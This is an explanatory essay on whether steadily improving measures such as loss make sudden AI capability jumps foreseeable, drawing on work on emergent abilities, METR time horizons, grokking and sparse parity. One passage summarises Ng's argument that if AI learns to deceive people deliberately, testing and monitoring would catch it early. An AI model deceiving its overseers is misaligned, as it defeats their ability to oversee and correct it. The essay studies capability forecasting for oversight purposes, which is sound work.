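# Whether continuous underlying progress makes sudden AI capability gains predictable

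## From "the jump is a measurement effect" to "the jump was foreseeable"

In machine learning, a sudden capability gain is a rapid change from failure to success at a task, either during the training of one neural network or between one model size and the next. Researchers studying such jumps have often found an underlying quantity that improved steadily throughout. This does not by itself show that someone watching that quantity could have foreseen the jump. Whether jumps can be foreseen matters most for abilities that people would want to know about in advance, such as breaking into computer systems.

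Most of the debate concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The *loss*, also called log-perplexity, is the model's average error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, averaged over a body of text, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 90% would have a loss of 0.11.

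Training starts from random parameter values. This random starting point is called the *seed*, and two runs can differ only in their seed. During training, developers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, and can test each one as if it were a finished model. They test models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions. Many benchmarks give no partial credit, so a model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

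### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Loss falls as a power law with the amount of training computation (measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP), the number of parameters or the quantity of data. A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Developers can use these *scaling laws* to estimate a larger model's loss before training it.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave the first clear statement that the same models have predictable loss and unpredictable specific abilities. Its simplest example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of models from OpenAI. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters on MMLU, a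 multiple-choice exam where guessing gives an average score of 25%, and 60% at 280 billion.

Performance on one task can change quickly while loss barely moves, because loss averages over an enormous range of text and any one task is a tiny part of it. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than daily conditions. They add that smooth general scaling does not imply smooth scaling on any particular task. They also raise a problem that no scaling curve can solve. A language model accepts any input, so its developers may not learn that it has an ability until somebody happens to try it.

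Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and inferred that nobody could predict it simply by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. On a plot of score against scale, the score stays flat near the level of guessing, then rises steeply.

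The idea of a sudden capability gain combines two properties. *Sharpness* is how fast the change happens, and *unpredictability* is how hard it is to say beforehand at what scale it will happen. A change can have one property without the other. For example, water boils abruptly, but at a temperature anyone can look up.

One of the cases Wei and colleagues collected shows real unpredictability. Given a single example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different design. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind with 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance without that redesign. The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. On 14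 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while two models more than twice its size did not.

"Unpredictable" in this sense means that the jump could not be predicted by extrapolating the same score from smaller models. Another method might do better. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, ask what "cannot be predicted" means in the definition, and point out that emergence in complexity science does not require abruptness either.

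### The measurement argument

In 2023 three researchers at Stanford offered an explanation of the jumps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start by supposing that loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

loss(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^α, with *c* > 0 and α < 0

The probability of getting a single token right is then *p* = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls. Suppose an answer takes *L* tokens and scores a point only if all of them are correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is about *p*^*L*. The authors concede that independence is false, and use it as an approximation. The expected number of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *p*), so a score that counts them changes linearly with *p*.

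The numbers below follow from those two formulas.

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens in a 10-token answer | Chance that a 5-token answer is fully right | Chance that a 10-token answer is fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 32.8% | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 77.4% | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 95.1% | 90.4% |

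As *p* rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the ten-token score stays below 3%, but between 0.80 and 0.95 it rises by almost fifty percentage points. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

The smoothly improving quantity, here *p*, is called a *progress measure*. The rule that converts it into a success rate, here raising it to the power *L*, is a *link function*. The *threshold* is the value of the progress measure at which the behaviour starts to succeed, or to matter in practice.

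Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens one must change to reach the right answer, instead of all-or-nothing accuracy, the sharp rise became gradual. Testing on more questions showed that even the small models had above-chance accuracy. Accuracy also fell about geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*^*L* requires. In BIG-Bench, they found emergent abilities under only 4 of its 39 preferred metrics, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases. They also created apparent emergence in image models by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a cut-off.

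*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) provides good evidence about the sharpness of the jumps, but much less about their unpredictability. Its tests confirmed predictions about how a curve changes with the metric, the number of questions or the length of the answer. None of them used small models to predict a larger model's score before anyone had measured it. The GPT-3 curves also rest on the four model sizes then available to the public. The preprint includes a warning, which readers often missed, against reading it as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

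### The step to foreseeability

The paper repeatedly uses the phrase "smooth, continuous, predictable", which made it easy to go from calling the jump a measurement effect to calling it foreseeable. Within days of the preprint, others had done so. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported the metric argument and then, under a subheading saying that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable", told readers not to worry about stumbling onto it. It quoted Schaeffer: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

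In a LessWrong post sharing the paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Barnett (2023) gave two reasons why the result seemed important. One was that if AI abilities are predictable, people can forecast dangerous capabilities instead of being taken by surprise. Barnett sensibly proposed building many benchmarks to measure how capabilities improve with scale. But the argument depends on abilities being predictable, which still needed to be proved.

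The computer scientist Andrew Ng went further in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter to newsletter readers that explains the metric argument with a combination lock. If the odds of getting each of ten digits right improve gradually, the odds of getting all ten will seem to leap. Ng concludes from this, and from the gradual development of systems such as GPT-3, that if AI ever learns to deceive people deliberately, they will notice long beforehand and be able to step in, provided they keep testing and monitoring. But the lock supports the opposite conclusion about as well. Someone who sees only whether it opens gets almost no warning, and counting the correct digits helps only if they also know how many digits there are.

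*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a text on AI agents, still uses this framing and describes the metrics underlying the jumps as following a "smooth, predictable power law".

### Early replies

Objections came quickly, several of them in the LessWrong discussion of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. One commenter argued that people want to know whether a given capability will appear in the model now in training, so its emergence is a mirage if and only if extrapolating a smooth surrogate metric can answer that question. Another observed that one can always redraw a steadily rising curve as a straight line once its shape is known, which is very different from predicting the curve.

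The same discussion reproduces an imaginary interview by the writer Gwern. In it, a forecaster can extend a straight line of falling loss but cannot say at what loss a model could hack computers, which ability will come next, or whether anyone has written down predictions.

One participant defended the paper by arguing that giving partial credit for nearly correct answers is a natural idea that somebody might have had even without a jump to explain away, and predicted that progress on most benchmarks would stay smooth under the same measures. Someone in the thread also gave the plainest account of why the dispute matters, saying that a model that suddenly learns to hack is worrying even if the scale at which this happens is known, and much more worrying if nobody can say what that scale is.

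Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 definition, argued in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks people want the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is arbitrary. Wei agreed that a smooth surrogate metric would be very significant if it made the exact-match score predictable. Wei described how researchers might do this by measuring loss and accuracy on small models, extrapolating the loss to a large model, and mapping the result to accuracy. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that this could be done, and called it an open question.

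A year before the mirage paper, Wei and colleagues had already observed smooth improvement on six BIG-Bench tasks. Loss improved at model sizes where accuracy was still flat, but they reported that this did not let them predict the scale at which the ability would appear. Both sides had therefore made the same observation but disagreed about what it could be used for.

Some jumps also survive a change of metric. Wei showed that on one task, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a kink that breaks the earlier trend. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) rescored checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese-language exam, with two continuous measures. The scores still began to improve only after general training loss had fallen below a certain value. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine, for *How Quickly Do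 Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". The computer scientist Tianshi Li replied that the mirage paper does not explain how to tell when, or on which metrics, abrupt improvement will come, and that in this sense the abilities are still unpredictable. Schaeffer, the mirage paper's lead author, soon took up the forecasting problem with Schoelkopf and other colleagues. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) asks what makes benchmark scores so much harder to predict than loss.

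In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) accepts more of the metric argument than most critics do, but denies that it settles whether jumps are predictable. He pictures an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps grows gradually with practice, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Real tasks that involve reasoning are often many hurdles in a row, and failing one can spoil the whole attempt. If people could list the hurdles and measure progress on each, they could calculate the combined success rate. But they often do not know how to break a complex task into simpler predictable parts, especially before anything has solved it. Barak therefore concludes that even people who can precisely predict a model's loss may not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

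### Thresholds in the world

Changing the metric can only help so much, because some tasks have a real threshold for success. An exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, runs or fails. If 95% of its characters are right but it crashes, the attacker has gained nothing. Similarly, a mathematical proof with one invalid step that nobody can repair proves nothing. In such cases all-or-nothing scoring records something real. A smooth partial-credit curve may still be a useful instrument, but it measures something other than the capability people were worried about.

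For many other tasks, such as translation and summarization, one output can be somewhat better than another, so the smooth score may be closer to what users care about than any pass mark.

Even where the outcome is all-or-nothing, the point at which an ability becomes important depends on how people use it. A model that writes a working exploit in 1% of attempts is nearly useless to someone with a single try, but someone who can make 300 independent attempts and check which ones worked has a 95% chance of at least one success. For the second user, the ability matters at a success rate so low that a hundred-question benchmark would record about one pass, and often none.

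### Three meanings of "predictable"

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

A jump was *predictable in principle* if a forecaster with the right theory and measurements could have used the facts available beforehand to work out roughly when it would come. The formula *p*^*L* supports the claim that jumps are predictable in this sense. If loss on the task follows a known law and the link function is also known, the forecaster can calculate when the jump will come.

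A jump is *explicable afterwards* if, once it has happened, somebody can point to a quantity that improved smoothly and show how it produced the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues showed this for a good number of reported cases by rescoring the answers of existing models. Their explanation is somewhat convincing because the same few simple measures worked across many tasks, whereas a measure fitted separately to each jump would explain very little.

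A jump was *forecast in advance* if somebody committed to a prediction before it happened, naming the ability, the scale or date, and a margin of error, so that others could score the prediction and count the false alarms. "We should be able to see it coming" is a promise of this kind of forecast, but the evidence for it in 2023 was of the other two kinds.

The ten-token column of the table shows how wide the gap is. A forecaster who has watched the chance per token climb smoothly from 0.50 to 0.80 sees a score of only about 11%. To predict that the score will soon reach 60%, the forecaster must also know that a full answer takes ten tokens, that errors are close to independent, and how much more training or scale will bring the chance per token to 0.95. All of this is easy to read off the results after the jump, but before any model has shown the ability, the smooth trend can be used to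 estimate at most the training or scale required, and only if the trend continues.

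## What continuity does and does not guarantee

A simple mathematical model shows what smooth progress guarantees and what a forecaster has to find out some other way. Let *s*(*t*) be the value of a progress measure at time *t*, where *t* may count training steps, parameters or calendar days. A behaviour fails until *s*(*t*) reaches a threshold τ, then succeeds. The jump comes at the crossing time *T*, when *s*(*t*) first equals τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, uses almost the same model, in which a score rises with the logarithm of scale and a benchmark records only whether the score has passed τ.

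If *s* is continuous, and lies below τ at one time and above it later, it must equal τ somewhere in between. Mathematicians call this the intermediate value theorem, and it is all that continuity adds. It applies to a crossing that has already happened. It does not establish that *s* will ever reach τ, and it gives no date. To work out *T* beforehand, a forecaster needs five more things:

- Somebody has named the behaviour to watch for. Nobody can set a threshold for an ability that nobody has thought of.
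- The forecaster has identified *s* before the jump, from among the many quantities that change during training.
- The forecaster can read *s* while the behaviour still fails. A score that stays at zero until the first success is no use for this. Neither is an internal quantity that researchers can find only by dissecting a model that already has the ability.
- The forecaster can extrapolate *s* from its present value to τ, which takes either a law governing its motion or a long and dependable trend.
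- The forecaster knows τ. Where success rises gradually, this means knowing the link function.

If any one of these is missing, the date of a capability gain may remain uncertain. This happened to Wei and colleagues, who could see the loss improving but did not know how low it had to go. In July 2026, Zhao still listed forecasting a threshold from small-scale results and internal variables as an open problem.

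### A smooth curve can have any steepness

The S-shaped curve *s*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*kt*)) is continuous for every value of *k*, as are its slope and the slope of its slope. It climbs from 1% to 99% in 9.2/*k* units of time, which is about nine units when *k* = 1 and less than a hundredth of a unit when *k* = 1,000. If the steeper curve represented a model's success rate, someone who tested the model once per unit could see almost no success at one test and almost complete success at the next, even though the curve is smooth.

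Zhao describes families of smooth curves in which each curve is steeper than the one before, so that in the limit they become a step. A series of models can behave the same way, so showing that every model built so far has a smooth curve does not limit how abrupt the next one will be.

A limit on how fast *s* can rise gives an earliest date for reaching the threshold τ. If *s* can rise by at most *M* per unit of time, it needs at least (τ − *s*)/*M* units to get there. For example, a measure now at 0.6 that can gain at most 0.05 per thousand training steps cannot reach 0.8 in fewer than 4,000 steps. Setting a latest date would also require a minimum rate, because *s* might slow down or stop.

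The bound on how fast a measure can rise also can't be inferred from its past data. If a measure doubles every day, it gains as much in the next day as in its whole history, so the fastest rise observed so far will always underestimate the maximum.

### How accurately someone can date the crossing

Suppose that near the threshold *s* rises along a roughly straight line. If the forecaster's reading of *s* is too high or too low, the whole line shifts up or down, and its crossing point shifts sideways by the error divided by the slope. A mistake about τ has the same effect. Together they give

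timing error ≈ (error in *s* + error in τ) / slope

Adding the two errors gives the worst case. If they are random and unrelated, they partly cancel, so the square root of the sum of their squares is a better estimate. The formula fails if the slope changes much within the error window.

If *s* is uncertain by 0.02 and τ by 0.03, the gap between them is uncertain by up to 0.05. When *s* gains 0.05 per thousand steps, that makes the crossing date uncertain by 1,000 steps, and when it gains a tenth as much, by 10,000 steps. Slow progress therefore makes the crossing date harder to predict, although it also leaves more time to react. If the measure levels off just below the estimated threshold, it might cross the true threshold very soon or never cross it.

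Data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, show the size of this effect. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so we can let *s* count doublings, which makes the slope one doubling per doubling time. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's estimate for the period since 2023 as 131 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, in November.

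The horizons are much less certain than these trends. They depend on how long each task takes people, which METR estimates from only a few attempts, or guesses where nobody succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings wide. Dividing either number of doublings by the trend's slope converts it to days.

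| Doubling time | Error in the date if horizons are off by a factor of 2.3 | Range of dates if a horizon lies between 5.3 and 66 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 236 days | 713 days |
| 131 days | 157 days | 477 days |
| 110 days | 132 days | 400 days |

Some of this error cancels if the threshold is on the same scale as the estimates. A bias that inflates every METR estimate equally doesn't affect a forecast of when METR's own estimate will reach 100 hours, but the full error carries into a forecast of when a model will be able to do a real project that takes a person 100 hours.

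An error in the slope matters more the further ahead the crossing is. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, which would add about ten weeks to the uncertainty of a forecast two years ahead. The choice of period matters far more. Going from a horizon of 5 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, takes five doublings, which is 980 days at the first rate in the table, 655 at the second and 550 at the third. The forecaster has to decide which rate will hold in future, and cannot settle that from the fit to past data.

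### The start of an S-curve fits many endings

Many quantities speed up at first and later level off. The standard description of this is the logistic curve, whose rate of change is

*k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*)

where *k* is the growth rate and *L* the ceiling. While *y* is far below *L*, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost a pure exponential. Data from this period determine *k* well and contain very little information about *L*.

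*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which early measurements contain no information about the ceiling. It replaces the term that slows growth in the logistic equation with one that stays at exactly 1 until *y* reaches half the ceiling, and then falls. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are then identical up to *y* = 0.25, so even infinitely many perfect measurements below that point could not tell them apart. If the growth rate *k* is 1, the curves with ceilings of 2 and 5 take 1.16 units of time to rise from 0.25 to a threshold of 0.8. The curve with a ceiling of 1 takes 1.39, and the curve with a ceiling of 0.5 never reaches the threshold.

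A forecaster can avoid this ambiguity by assuming the curve is logistic, since three exact readings determine a logistic curve. But real readings are noisy, and the assumption may be wrong. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty". The same difficulty affects broken scaling laws, which are power laws with bends.

Fits to early data also tend to place the turning point too close to the present and the ceiling too low. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production kept growing. A July 2020 paper used a logistic model to predict that COVID-19 infections worldwide would total 14.12 million. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that fitting programs flatten the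 curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. It advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling.

In a recent example from AI, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for leading models released up to November 2025. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, a few months before the end of the data, which is where such fits usually put it. They intended the fit to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to serve as a forecast itself, and said that the data alone could not rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. The slowdown did not arrive, and the doubling time Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 is shorter than the earlier ones.

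Ge and colleagues also made a still-useful theoretical argument that treats capability as a product of several technologies, such as basic training on text and later training in step-by-step reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They proved that if the turning points are spaced out, capability keeps growing quickly until the last one has passed. Nobody can tell from the overall curve how many technologies are still to come. On this account, whether the trend continues depends on inventions that do not yet appear in the data.

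Knowledge of the process helps a good deal before the turning point, when more data of the same kind helps little. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy readings from the early part of a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. When they had to estimate the growth rate as well, their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88. When they knew the growth rate, it was 1.04, though any single estimate was far less certain than the average. A known ceiling also helps. Test accuracy, for instance, cannot exceed 100%, whereas a time horizon has no maximum.

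### Small errors in long tasks

Even a forecaster who knows exactly where *s* is going can be badly wrong about the behaviour, because the link function may magnify small errors. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is *p*^100, as with all-or-nothing scoring of several tokens, except that *p* is now the reliability of each step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inverts the formula to find the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate. For a rate of one half, this is ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps.

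| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 98.5% | 22% | 46 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

A forecaster who puts the per-step reliability at 99%, give or take half a percentage point, can conclude only that the model will complete the task between 22% and 61% of the time. Even a 95% confidence interval that narrow takes about 1,500 independent trials of single steps.

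The last column shows why progress can look slow by one measure and fast by another. Each time the error rate per step halves, the length of task a model can complete roughly doubles. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate, but would barely show on a chart of step accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points out that time horizons can therefore grow exponentially even while gains in step accuracy shrink.

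All these numbers assume that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the model never repairs a mistake. If errors are not independent, the average reliability of the steps barely constrains how often the whole task succeeds. With 100 steps at 99% reliability each, 99% of attempts would succeed if the errors all fell in the same 1% of attempts, but none would succeed if every attempt contained exactly one error, with these errors spread evenly across the steps.

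In experiments with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, accuracy per step has both risen and fallen during a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long task to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after their first error. A forecaster who assumed that accuracy would stay at its starting level in such tasks would be too optimistic.

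*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found the opposite on long sequences of requests to other software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it attempted them one at a time. If its chance of passing each segment were independent of the others, it would pass 20 in a row about 35% of the time. It did so 72.7% of the time, which would require a 98.4% pass rate per segment under independence. One reason is that a model that passes the early segments in an environment tends to pass the later ones too. Another is that the long version did not require the model to pass every intermediate check again.

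*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats *p*^*N* as only a baseline for this reason. In its simple model of an agent that can notice and repair its own errors, success over long tasks depends mainly on how often the agent does so. An agent that became better at catching its mistakes might therefore start completing long tasks while its accuracy per step stayed the same, and someone who tracked only that accuracy could miss the improvement.

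### Finding a measure after the jump

After a jump has happened, it is easy to find a smooth quantity that seems to predict it. Any quantity that rose throughout training had some value at the moment of the jump, and setting a threshold at that value gives a perfect fit. This works for the number of training steps completed and the total distance the parameters have moved, and a neural network has millions of other candidates. Because the threshold was chosen to match a single jump, the fit is no evidence that the quantity predicts jumps. Testing that requires checking whether the same quantity reaches the same threshold at the next jump, in a run that was not used to choose either.

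In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) define a progress measure as any function of the training algorithm's state that is predictive of the time remaining until the network succeeds. "Predictive" means only that the two are not statistically independent, so a measure that improved forecasts very slightly would qualify. They note that many trivial progress measures exist. For an algorithm that works through a fixed list of hypotheses until it reaches the right one, an obvious progress measure is the number of hypotheses it has already tried.

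Their definition of a progress measure excludes only *memoryless* processes, in which the distribution of the time remaining is the same however long the process has already run. For example, someone who tries a lock's 1,000 possible combinations at random, without keeping a record, has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each attempt. After 5,000 failures, they should still expect to need another 1,000 attempts, and nothing about their situation gives warning of success. If they instead write down each failure and never repeat one, only 100 combinations remain after 900 failures, and the length of their list is a progress measure.

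The claim that some progress measure underlies a sudden gain is weak, because it rules out only that training was like random guessing with no memory. Barak and colleagues wanted to refute that idea for a small task, learning the parity of a few hidden inputs, and any progress measure was enough to do so. Forecasting requires much more, because someone has to find the measure before the gain happens, and it has to narrow down the date by a useful amount.

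A measure of steady progress can exist without anyone being able to find it in advance. In the parity task, one can see progress by watching the weights attached to the relevant inputs, but picking out those weights requires knowing which inputs are relevant, which is what the network has to learn. The researchers knew because they had set the problem, but for an ability that no model yet has, there may be nobody who knows what to measure.

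### When a sharp jump is easy to date

Abrupt change can still be predictable. The same paper by Barak and colleagues contains an idealised version of the parity task in which all five conditions hold, so a forecaster could predict almost exactly when a very sharp jump would occur.

The network in this version multiplies together three weighted sums, each taken over its own group of inputs. One input in each group is relevant to the answer. Suppose that every weight starts at 1, and that training proceeds in infinitely small steps with unlimited data. The irrelevant weights then stay where they are. Each relevant weight *w* grows at a rate equal to its own square, which gives

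*w*(*t*) = 1/(1 − *t*)

The weight reaches 2 at *t* = 0.5, 10 at *t* = 0.9 and 100 at *t* = 0.99, and becomes infinite at *t* = 1. It grows smoothly until then, but its growth rate has no upper limit.

With 10,000 inputs in each group, the network's error rate stays above 49% for the first 97% of this time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and then falls below 1% before *t* = 0.997. Barak and colleagues proved that the flat period takes up a growing share of the total time as the groups get larger. Anyone plotting accuracy would have almost no warning of the drop, though they could have calculated its timing before training began if they knew the equation and the starting weights.

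In this case the steepness makes the jump's date easier to predict. The error rate drops below 49% when *w* is about 35, and below 1% when it is about 271. Two forecasters whose thresholds differed nearly eightfold would still give dates less than 3% apart, because *w* is rising so fast by then that the slope in the timing formula is very large. The date is more sensitive to the starting weights. If the relevant weights began at 0.9 instead of 1, the jump would come 11% later.

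The strongest argument that jumps are foreseeable is that forecasters can often get close enough to these conditions without an exact equation. They can name the abilities that matter and build tests for them, and earlier models may show roughly where a threshold lies. Many decisions also require much less precision than an exact date. A developer deciding whether to test a model for dangerous abilities halfway through training needs to know only whether the jump could come before the run ends, and an error of several thousand steps may not change the answer.

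## Hidden progress found in small models after the fact

The belief that networks improve steadily before their test scores suddenly jump is based largely on experiments with small networks and mathematical tasks. Researchers know how to solve these tasks exactly, so they can look inside a network for parts of the solution while its score is still no better than guessing.

### Sparse parity

Barak and colleagues, who studied an idealised parity network whose jump can be timed from an equation, also trained ordinary networks on the parity task. Each example is a list of *n* numbers, each +1 or −1 at random. The label is the product of the numbers at *k* fixed positions, and the network has to discover which positions those are. If *n* is 50 and *k* is 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A guess with two right positions and one wrong one matches the label exactly half the time,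 the same as chance, so accuracy doesn't measure how close a guess is.

Many kinds of network learned the task, with up to 30 inputs and four relevant ones, in under 100,000 training steps. In nearly all of them, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. This was probably not the result of random search, because random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of a million runs of one set-up did.

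Barak and colleagues explain the hidden progress by looking at how training changes each weight. Suppose one unit of the network starts with all its weights at 1, so it adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

1. Training pushes each weight by an amount that depends on the label multiplied by that weight's input, averaged over the examples in which +1s outnumber −1s.
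2. If the input is relevant, this multiplication cancels it out of the label, because any +1 or −1 multiplied by itself is 1. A product of *k* − 1 inputs remains.
3. If the input is irrelevant, the multiplication adds it to the label, giving a product of *k* + 1 inputs.
4. Whether +1s outnumber −1s correlates more strongly with a product of few inputs than with a product of many. The relevant weights therefore get a larger push.

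The difference between the two pushes is called a *Fourier gap*, because these correlations are the Fourier coefficients of the majority function. With 31 inputs, two of them relevant, the average push is 0.072 on a relevant weight and 0.0025 on an irrelevant one. In a batch of 128 examples, chance adds an error of about 0.06 to each push, which nearly hides the difference. Over 100 batches, if the weights stay close to their starting values, the pushes on a relevant weight add up to about 7.2, while the chance errors partly cancel and reach only about 0.6. The loss starts to fall visibly only once the relevant weights are larger than all the others.

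The gap shrinks quickly as *k* grows. The number of examples needed to detect it at the start of training grows roughly as *n*^(*k*−1), which helps explain why the flat period can be so long.

Barak and colleagues tracked this progress in several ways. They plotted the individual weights, and they calculated the Fourier gap by averaging over every possible input. The gap tended to grow during training, which their theory does not explain. They also plotted the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. Unlike the other two measures, this one does not require knowing which inputs are relevant. It rose during the flat period, and its rise looked clearly different from that in a network trained on random labels.

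That last measure comes closest to something a forecaster could have used. Barak and colleagues chose it based on their theory of how networks learn parity, which required understanding the task but not having a finished network. However, they did not work out how large the change has to be before the network succeeds, so someone watching the measure would have known that the network was learning something, but not when the error would fall.

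### Modular addition

*Grokking* is a jump in performance on new examples that comes long after a network has memorised its training examples. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models. The task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113.

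The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues then took the finished network apart and found that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each number *a* into the angle 2π*ka*/113, stored as a sine and a cosine. The whole number *k* is called a frequency.
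2. It combines the sines and cosines for *a* and *b* into the sine and cosine for *a* + *b*, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is correct.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies.

A single frequency does not separate the answers well. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. This network used five of the 56 possible frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything else from its outputs, its loss fell by 70%, but deleting any one of the five raised it substantially.

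This gave them two progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when its outputs keep only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the rotation circuit improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed from the outputs. It rises when the network starts to rely on the circuit for examples it had previously memorised. They calculated both for earlier checkpoints and found three phases of training.

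| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Excluded loss therefore began to rise about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. The network had already built its circuit before that drop, but what it had memorised still interfered with its answers to new pairs. Training included *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The circuit could produce the same answers as memorisation with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised part. Test accuracy jumped during this cleanup.

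To calculate these measures, Nanda and colleagues needed the key frequencies, which they read off the finished network. Those frequencies would have been little use for monitoring another run, because four more networks that differed only in their random seed used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. All five networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

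A footnote in their paper describes a way around this, which is to calculate excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest value. This gives broadly similar curves and requires knowing only that the network will use some frequencies, so the measure could be calculated during a new run. But they could not tell in advance what value it would have when the jump came, and said predicting the timing would need further theory.

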